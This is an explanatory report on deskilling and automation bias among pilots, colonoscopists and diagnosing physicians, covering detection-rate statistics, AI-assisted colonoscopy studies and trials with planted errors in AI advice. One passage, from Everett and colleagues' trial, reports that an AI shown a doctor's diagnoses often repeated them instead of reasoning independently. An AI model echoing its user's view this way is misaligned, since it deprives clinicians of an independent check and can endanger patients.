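US training rules require airline pilots to fly certain maneuvers by hand, including stall recovery, a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, and flight without reliable airspeed readings. On ordinary flights, the airline and the captain largely decide how much pilots fly by hand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, when conditions allow. This guidance is not binding, and neither are the recommendations in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which the agency updated in June.

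The FAA sets no minimum number of hours of manual flying, and advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month unless they have validated scientific evidence for them. *Flying the Needles* supports the idea that recent practice helps, but it compared pilots who already flew short-haul or long-haul routes, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The study also can't show how many hours would be enough.

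Practicing the physical movements of flying also may not preserve the thinking skills. A pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director is still following a computer's steering instructions, and Casner and colleagues doubted that this keeps instrument skills sharp. Turning off the flight director too would help, but the pilot could still leave all the navigation to the computer. In its guidance, the FAA treats decision-making and awareness of position as part of manual flying, and says accident reports show a pattern of manual-flying errors linked to weak cognitive skills.

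In Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practiced dealing with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better than the others. The number is small, but one possible reason is that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The FAA similarly says that pilots know the required exercises so well that these may reveal little about underlying skill, and it recommends adding unexpected ones. But Bainbridge noted that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so for such faults trainers can only teach general strategies and have people practice solving problems with what they know.

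Airlines differ in how much manual flying they let pilots practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a training consultancy's survey of about 23 airlines. All the European airlines said they trained manual flying both in simulators and on ordinary flights, but respondents commented that many airlines discourage or forbid it with passengers aboard. Some pilots also avoid it because the airline's flight-data monitoring, which is meant to catch poor flying, might flag them for straying outside set limits. Thirty percent of those surveyed admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand. An airline could find out whether more practice helps by testing pilots on unfamiliar failures before and after changing its rules.

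## Colonoscopy: a skill whose failures the doctor does not see

A doctor who overlooks a growth during a colonoscopy sees what looks like a healthy bowel and gets no sign of the mistake, whereas a pilot who drifts off course can usually see it on an instrument.

In a colonoscopy, an *endoscopist* passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and can often remove them immediately. The camera produces about 50,000 frames in one examination, and a growth may be recognizable in only a few of them.

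When the doctor removes a growth, a laboratory examines it and reports whether it was an adenoma, so the doctor learns about false alarms. A missed growth never reaches the laboratory. It may become a cancer years later or never cause any trouble. If another doctor finds it at the next colonoscopy, nobody can be sure it was there during the earlier one. Researchers can count misses by having a patient examined twice in a row, but hospitals don't do this routinely.

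### Why a fall in detection takes hundreds of procedures to see

Hospitals instead track each doctor's *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE, 2024) says the rate is critical to evaluating endoscopists. The US target is 35 percent for patients over 45 (Schoenfeld, 2024, *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*).

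A doctor's adenoma detection rate predicts patients' risk of a cancer appearing after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* summarizes two large studies of these cancers. In one, the risk was 10 to 12 times higher for patients whose doctors had detection rates below 20 percent. In the other, each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3 percent lower risk. If two doctors see similar patients and one finds fewer adenomas, that doctor is probably missing more.

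Suppose a doctor's adenoma detection rate falls from 28 to 22 percent. Six patients in every 100 now go home with adenomas that the doctor would once have found. A single examination that finds no adenomas doesn't reveal the decline, because that happened 72 percent of the time before and happens 78 percent of the time now. Even 100 procedures are too few, because the rates in two batches of 100 would differ by six points or more over a third of the time if the doctor's skill had not changed.

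MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, calculated how often a statistical test would pick up a change in one doctor's detection rate. The table gives their results for a change between 36 and 26 percent. The last column applies the standard formula to a smaller fall, equal to the one a study in Poland found.

| Procedures in each period | Chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 26% | Chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% |
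|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 11% |
| 200 | 61% | 28% |
| 500 | 94% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 87% |

A doctor would need about 820 procedures before the smaller fall and 820 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Many doctors never perform nearly that many. *Sustained success in endoscopic performance*, a study of Ireland's national registry, covers 703 endoscopists. Nearly half averaged fewer than 100 colonoscopies a year, so they would each need more than eight years of records before the change and more than eight years after it.

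### Software that marks growths on the screen

Since the late 2010s, companies have developed AI systems that analyze the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that in 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used such a system and 36.7 percent when they did not. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. At Stanford, where Zhou works, the rate was 40.1 percent with the AI and 41.8 percent without it, and the unit stopped using the system.

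Many of the extra adenomas are tiny. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review, notes that no randomized trial has yet shown the AI reduces cancers or deaths. A doctor who gets used to the boxes might also search less carefully when they are absent.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 procedures after the AI arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

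The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). When they worked without it afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centers and rose for only four of the endoscopists.

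The fall is too large to be explained by chance alone, but the introduction of AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. Including AI-assisted procedures, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found less even if the AI had not affected their skills.

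Patients in the later group were also slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for the reason. They also had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Trials show that doctors find more adenomas when they withdraw it more slowly, so a doctor who started to hurry could find fewer without having lost any skill.

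The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. In these, doctors at the same centers found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 percent), still below the 28.4 percent found without help before the AI arrived. In a randomized trial, this system had raised detection by about 20 percent of the unaided rate. If it did the same in Poland, doctors who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21 percent of the later patients without AI, close to the 22.4 percent they did find. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. But it could also mean that the doctors had lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

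Budzyń and colleagues think that deskilling may also have distorted trials of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and get worse at examining the others without it, AI will look better than it is. In Poland, AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with days without AI, but nothing compared with the months before it was introduced. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors who worked without AI had been using it elsewhere.

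Other measures in the study did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy went from 0.54 to 0.43, while the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says this is hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. That objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The steady figure for advanced adenomas is more reassuring, although these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

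In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique gives a likely reason for the difference: large growths and cancers are easier to see. Siddique also concludes that the best performers have the most to lose, because the centers with the highest rates before AI fell furthest. One fell 12.1 points from 39.7 percent. But a center with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some luck, and its rate would tend to fall anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this.

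Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose one in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking growths. A doctor who kept this habit on days without AI would miss more growths, with the same result for patients as a lost skill, but could presumably recover by searching actively again.

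van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote one of several letters in response, under the same title as the study. In their reply, three of the study's authors described it as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

### No clear fall in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more. Six doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

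| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |
| Inexperienced doctors | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |

The experienced doctors' rate barely changed from the period before AI to the period after it (odds ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on (odds ratio 1.43), then returned to roughly their starting rate (1.03).

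The inexperienced doctors probably kept almost none of their gain, although the table appears to show that they kept more than half. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, while some of the doctors with higher rates did far more. If every doctor had gone back to their old rate, this change in who did the work would still have raised the group's figure to 35.8 percent.

An individual doctor could learn little from their own record. One experienced doctor went from 78 finds in 216 procedures to 74 in 260, a fall from 36.1 to 28.5 percent. That is larger than the average fall in Poland, but chance could still explain it.

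### Comparing Poland and Norway

A modest decline would fit both studies. Their confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89, which means a fall of roughly two to five percentage points for a doctor who starts at 28 percent. The Norwegian result makes a fall as large as the Polish one less likely for experienced doctors in Norway, but it does not rule out a smaller one. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference may be due to chance.

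The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. Pedersen and colleagues left out growths under 5 millimeters, so they could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones, where AI helps most. They did include serrated lesions, another type of precancerous growth, which Budzyń and colleagues mostly excluded. Their measure also relied on doctors' estimates of size. The inexperienced doctors had higher detection rates than the experienced ones in all three periods, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this group may have overestimated sizes or searched more carefully.

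The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. A simpler possibility is that the Norwegian doctors paid little attention to the boxes and so had little chance to become dependent on them. The experienced doctors among them found no more with the AI than without it, and some doctors in the study disliked its sound alerts.

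### Three years of use in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) looked for a slower decline at one Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half with AI and half without, with the two groups matched on factors that affect detection.

The researchers tracked performance over time with a running total of how far results were ahead of or behind an expected rate. If the expected rate is 30 percent, for instance, a doctor should find adenomas in 15 of 50 patients, and one who finds them in only 10 is five behind. A steady decline makes this total drift in one direction, so the decline can show up sooner than in a comparison of yearly averages.

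The researchers saw no such decline in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors with pre-AI detection rates of at least 25 percent improved, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, gives overall detection rates of 40.5 percent with AI and 32.4 percent without it. These doctors therefore seem to have had a useful tool for three years without getting worse at working without it.

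This is decent evidence against a large, lasting decline at that hospital. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, and the study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have improved more without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favorable editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

None of these studies tested never-skilling. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did compare doctors who trained with AI to doctors who trained without it. They report that the first group later performed better, but the comparison involved only six endoscopists.

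### What a registry can see

A clerk who has never held an endoscope can calculate a detection rate from a list of procedures and the laboratory's reports. The laboratory needs a skilled pathologist, but recognizing an adenoma under a microscope is a different skill from spotting one on a moving screen. So the strong claim that only someone who could have done the work can assess it is false for an endoscopist's overall record. It is closer to the truth for a single examination, because finding what the doctor missed requires someone with the same skill to look again. A registry might show that a hospital's doctors are missing adenomas in six more patients per 100, but the hospital can't use it to identify which patients to call back.

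The rate is also an imperfect guide to skill. A doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three others in the same patient gets the same credit as a doctor who finds all four. The rate also depends on which patients a doctor examines. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, the correlation between doctors' detection rates and their true ability was 0.61 when each doctor had done 50 procedures and 0.89 when each had done 1,000. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination raised the correlation at 1,000 procedures to 0.95. MacKenzie and colleagues knew of no endoscopy group that adjusted for anything except sex.

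Registries can help doctors improve as well as detect a decline. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has started to extract quality measures automatically from colonoscopy records, and Schoenfeld notes that automated feedback has helped endoscopists raise their detection rates. Doctors who would never notice the adenomas they missed can at least respond when their detection rate falls.

But a registry that pools procedures with and without AI can hide the decline it is meant to catch. Suppose doctors who used to find adenomas in 28 percent of patients now find them in 34 percent with AI and 22 percent without it. If they use AI for half their patients, the overall rate is still 28 percent. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals track the two rates separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

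If a hospital uses AI for every patient, it has no unaided detection rate to track. Its doctors still need to search for themselves, because the AI doesn't mark everything. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a July 2026 review, describes a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which AI cut the adenoma miss rate by 55 percent but made no significant difference to the miss rate for serrated lesions. A doctor who looks only where the AI draws boxes could miss more serrated lesions even as the adenoma detection rate rises. A hospital can check for this by also tracking serrated lesions, for which the US guidelines now set a target detection rate of 6 percent.

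To measure unaided skill, a hospital has to leave the AI off for some patients. It would need about 820 procedures without AI in each period it compares to have a good chance of noticing a six-point fall in detection. If AI raises detection by eight points, as in the pooled trials, about 65 patients in each period would go home with adenomas that the AI would have helped the doctor find. That number would be close to zero if the AI adds as little as it did at Stanford. Several hospitals could combine their records so that each does fewer procedures without AI, but they would then learn only whether their doctors had declined as a group.

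## Diagnosis: noticing what an AI's answer leaves out

A doctor diagnosing an illness can miss a disease because it never came to mind, and an AI's answer can leave out the same disease even if every statement in it is true. In a colonoscopy, by contrast, a growth that the doctor misses is at least in the part of the body the doctor is examining.

Diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year, according to an estimate cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. Medical Brief reports that nearly one in five US physicians already uses AI to help with diagnosis.

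### From findings to a diagnosis

Suppose a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department with severe pain in his left side, which started suddenly two hours ago and spreads to his groin. The doctor begins by gathering findings. The man has smoked for 50 years, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has never had a kidney stone. His blood pressure is 108/64, and there is a trace of blood in his urine.

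The doctor then thinks of possible causes. A kidney stone would explain both the pain and the blood, but so would a leaking abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's largest artery that has begun to bleed and can kill within hours.

A doctor weighing these causes has to consider how likely each one is and how much harm missing it would do. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 such men have a leaking aneurysm and most of the others have a kidney stone. A stone is by far the most likely cause, but a doctor who assumes it every time will send 30 of every 1,000 men home with a bleeding artery.

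So the doctor chooses an ultrasound scan of the aorta, which takes a few minutes and can distinguish the two causes. Suppose the scan shows a bulge in 29 of the 30 men with a leaking aneurysm and in 10 of the other 970. A bulge raises the chance of a leaking aneurysm from 3 percent to 74 percent (29 of 39), and a normal scan lowers it to about 0.1 percent (1 of 961). The doctor revises the diagnosis to fit the result, and does so again if the man gets worse.

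Doctors rarely go through these steps in strict order. Sánchez says that expert clinicians move between fast pattern recognition and deliberate checking, and that working memory holds only about four items. A doctor can therefore weigh only a few causes at once.

### A true but incomplete answer

Suppose the doctor pastes these notes into an AI. It answers that the man probably has a kidney stone, citing the sudden pain, its spread to the groin and the blood in his urine. It lists a kidney infection and a strained muscle as less likely causes, but doesn't mention the aorta. It recommends ibuprofen, plenty of water and a kidney scan within a week.

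| Part of the answer | How to check it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure is 108/64 | Compare it with the nurse's chart | Anyone |
| Kidney stones cause this kind of pain | Look it up | Anyone |
| Take ibuprofen | Look up whether it interacts with lisinopril | Anyone can find the warning, but a clinician has to decide how much it matters |
| Blood pressure gives no cause for alarm | Realize that 108/64 is low for a man whose usual reading is about 150/90 | A clinician |
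| A stone is the best explanation | Weigh his age, his smoking and the lack of earlier stones | A clinician |
| No dangerous cause is missing | Think of what else could cause the pain | A clinician |

A layperson can catch some omissions too. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes how an AI summary of a medical record might turn a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", or leave out a test whose result is still pending, which makes an open question look settled. Anyone who patiently compares the summary with the record can find both faults, because the record shows what the summary should contain. The same comparison would not reveal the missing "aneurysm" in the man's case, because no page of his record lists it.

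### What it takes to notice the gap

Somebody has to think of the aneurysm to notice that it is missing. Thinking of possible causes is part of making a diagnosis, so checking the AI's answer for omissions takes some of the same skill. Sánchez similarly suggests that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

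This argument supports the weak claim better than the strong one. A paramedic who once saw a doctor mistake an aneurysm for a kidney stone could catch this error without being able to diagnose most of the patients in the department. But nobody knows in advance which disease an AI will leave out, so someone checking its answers for all kinds of patients needs to know many diseases and how they present, which is much of what a diagnostician knows.

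Even people who have the skill leave things out. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians wrote plans for sample patients that included only 50.5 percent of what clinical guidelines recommend. They rarely proposed anything unsafe, but mostly omitted tests, treatments or safety checks. The figure probably understates what they would do in practice, because more than half of the cases fell outside ordinary primary care and doctors tend to write short notes. When they could see an AI's suggestions, their score on specialist cases doubled from 30.2 to 60.4 percent.

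AI systems can also leave out the correct diagnosis. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, one language model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3 percent of 143 difficult published cases. In the other 21.7 percent, a doctor using the list would have had to think of the correct diagnosis without its help.

A missing diagnosis is much easier to recognize once someone has named it. Medical Brief describes a real patient at a Boston hospital who had a blood clot in the lungs and was getting worse. The doctors thought the blood thinners were failing. An AI's answer included the possibility that the patient's lupus might be inflaming the lungs, which turned out to be correct. The doctors presumably knew that lupus can do this, but had not made the connection. A doctor who overlooks a disease gets no such reminder when the AI's answer also leaves it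 out.

### Could a checklist or a second system fill the gap?

A hospital could print a list of dangerous causes of pain in the side, with aneurysm at the top. A receptionist could compare the AI's answer with the list and see that the answer leaves out aneurysm. So someone without medical skill can independently check for a well-known mistake like this one, although doctors needed that skill to write the list.

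Someone still has to choose the right list, which is harder when a patient has several vague complaints. Testing for everything on a long list also causes false alarms. Suppose a list names 20 dangerous diseases, and the test for each gives a false alarm in 2 percent of patients who don't have it. If the false alarms are unrelated, about a third of healthy patients would get at least one. Deciding which diseases to test for therefore takes a clinician's sense of how likely each one is. General reminders to think again may not be enough either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which teaching medical students to interrupt their first impressions did not reduce diagnostic errors. That result isn't evidence against lists that name specific diseases.

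A second system could also supply the missing item, if it doesn't miss the same things as the first. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before they start using an AI, by having clinicians and the AI diagnose the same patients separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians are wrong in 95, the AI is wrong in 75, and both are wrong in 15. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 7, but some cases are hard for everyone.

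Even with that overlap, the AI is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong, so it could help a great deal. But the clinicians are right in 60 cases that the AI gets wrong. In these 140 cases, somebody has to decide whether to believe the clinician or the AI. Amoei and colleagues would send such disagreements to a second clinician who has not seen the case.

The second opinion also has to be independent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through difficult cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their diagnoses, and others gave theirs first. The researchers had told the AI to analyze each case before considering the doctor's view. Yet in a later analysis of 58 cases, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the AI's answer included every one of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of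 the time when it answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. An AI that sees a doctor's list may repeat it instead of looking for what is missing. A hospital could avoid this by hiding the list from the AI, but if one AI is checking another, both may make the same mistakes.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In 2025 Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical references. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a version with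 serious errors inserted into three of the six.

The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. These averages cover all six patients, but the flawed advice had planted errors for only three, so the loss on those three was probably larger. Doctors did not have to look at the advice, and only about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

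The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from help the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training did any good.

Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues on 72 physicians trained to use AI. All of them received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six patients, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians without these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is fairly good evidence that one AI system can help people use another, although the trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from the accuracy figure's.

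An AI's own mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

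In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did. This suggests that checking a citation can make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. However, the researchers did not vary the sources at random, so doctors who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. The questions also listed the possible answers, so the doctors did not have to think of a missing one themselves.

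### How much experience helps

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different amounts of training. They asked 623 laypeople to judge whether moles were cancerous, with help from an AI that was correct on 10 of the 12 images. When a language model explained the AI's answer, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the answer was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. When they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6.

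The study also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, and wrong AI answers barely changed their accuracy. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. If so, the doctors are protected because they can produce their own answer.

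But these doctors had little accuracy to lose, since their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI. The researchers therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This comparison is fairer, though a student who can't recognize skin diseases would count as deferential even without trusting the AI much. Doctors also became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer and a language model's explanation before making their own diagnosis.

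*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* shows how easily researchers can overestimate deference to AI. In this 2026 trial, pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction 120 times, and their final diagnosis matched it 93 times. In 81 of those 93 cases, however, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had already been wrong, so the AI turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one only 12 times. The larger problem was that pathologists and the AI had trouble with the same cases.

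Earlier studies had found strong effects with simpler AI systems. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

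| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Also in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that showing them a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

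A smaller breast-screening study comes closest to the aneurysm case, because the AI's error was failing to mark some cancers. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. The researchers deliberately included many such errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. Still, the comparison with unaided work suggests that using an AI can make people worse at noticing what it misses.

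Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. How hard the advice is to check may matter more than its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

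### Misled today or less skilled next year

These trials measure automation bias, which can mislead a doctor who has lost no skill. Without the bad advice, the same doctor might make the right diagnosis. Deskilling would show up as worse unaided performance after months or years of using the AI. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, notes that writers use "deskilling" for both problems. The two need different remedies, since a warning light might reduce automation bias but would not restore a lost skill.

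There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI makes doctors worse at reasoning through a diagnosis. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found only one study that directly measured skill loss. That was the Polish colonoscopy study, which concerns spotting growths on a screen. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) call deskilling a considerable threat to medicine but acknowledge that systematic evidence is limited.

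The evidence on never-skilling is also thin. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) mention a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning behind their flawless AI-written note. They also cite an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate than students who got no explanation. The anecdote may describe never-skilling, but the experiment again shows AI misleading people as they use it.

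Hospitals could study skill loss without taking the AI away from any patient. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so that each remains an independent check on the other. If hospitals kept these records for several years, they could see whether doctors' unaided lists of possible causes were getting worse. Measuring unaided skill in colonoscopy, by contrast, means leaving the AI off for some patients. The records might understate doctors' unaided skill, because doctors who know that an AI's answer is coming may put less effort into their own.

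### When to trust a doctor's intuition

An experienced doctor may feel that something is wrong with the AI's answer before being able to say what. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, had long disagreed about such feelings with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting these feelings.

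First, the environment must be regular enough that observable signs are reliably linked to what happens next. It can still involve chance, as in poker, where good players learn which bets pay off over time. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein thought individual stock prices were too unpredictable for anyone to develop real intuition about. Second, people need long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel sure of an intuition even when neither condition holds.

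Some parts of diagnosis meet both conditions. A doctor who suspects that an unconscious patient has low blood sugar can test for it in about a minute, give glucose and often see the patient wake up soon. After many such patients, the doctor's intuition about the next one deserves some trust.

The man with pain in his side is different. The link between his symptoms and an aneurysm is fairly regular, so the first condition is probably met. But if the doctor sends him home and he collapses, an ambulance may take him to another hospital, and the doctor may never hear about it. Leaking aneurysms are also rare. If the invented rate of 30 in 1,000 were right, a doctor who sees ten men like him a year would see one about every three years. Doctors therefore mostly have to learn about aneurysms from teachers and from other people's mistakes.

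The same doctor can therefore have good intuition about one disease and poor intuition about another, which Kahneman and Klein called *fractionated expertise*. This complicates the advice to let experienced doctors overrule an AI, because years of experience are weak evidence that a doctor got feedback on the disease in question.

Doctors also get poor feedback about the AI. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a program meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from that how the program performs overall.

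### When doctors' corrections make the answer worse

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that if an AI is more accurate than doctors, the doctors' corrections may do more harm than good. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they expect AI working alone to be ready for some, perhaps many, kinds of medical work by 2030. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in various fields, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people had been better than the AI, but made results worse when the AI had been better.

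Three studies of diagnosis fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues had 50 physicians work through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Everett and colleagues used the same cases in their trial, with a system designed to work more closely with doctors. *RareLens* (2026) tested an AI built for rare diseases and counted how often doctors and the AI handled a case correctly from start to finish.

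| Study | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

Everett and colleagues report two scores for doctors working with the AI, one for when the doctor answered first and one for when the AI did. They also give two different scores for the AI alone. Neither group of doctors in the trial scored significantly below the AI, so a better way of working together may close much of the gap.

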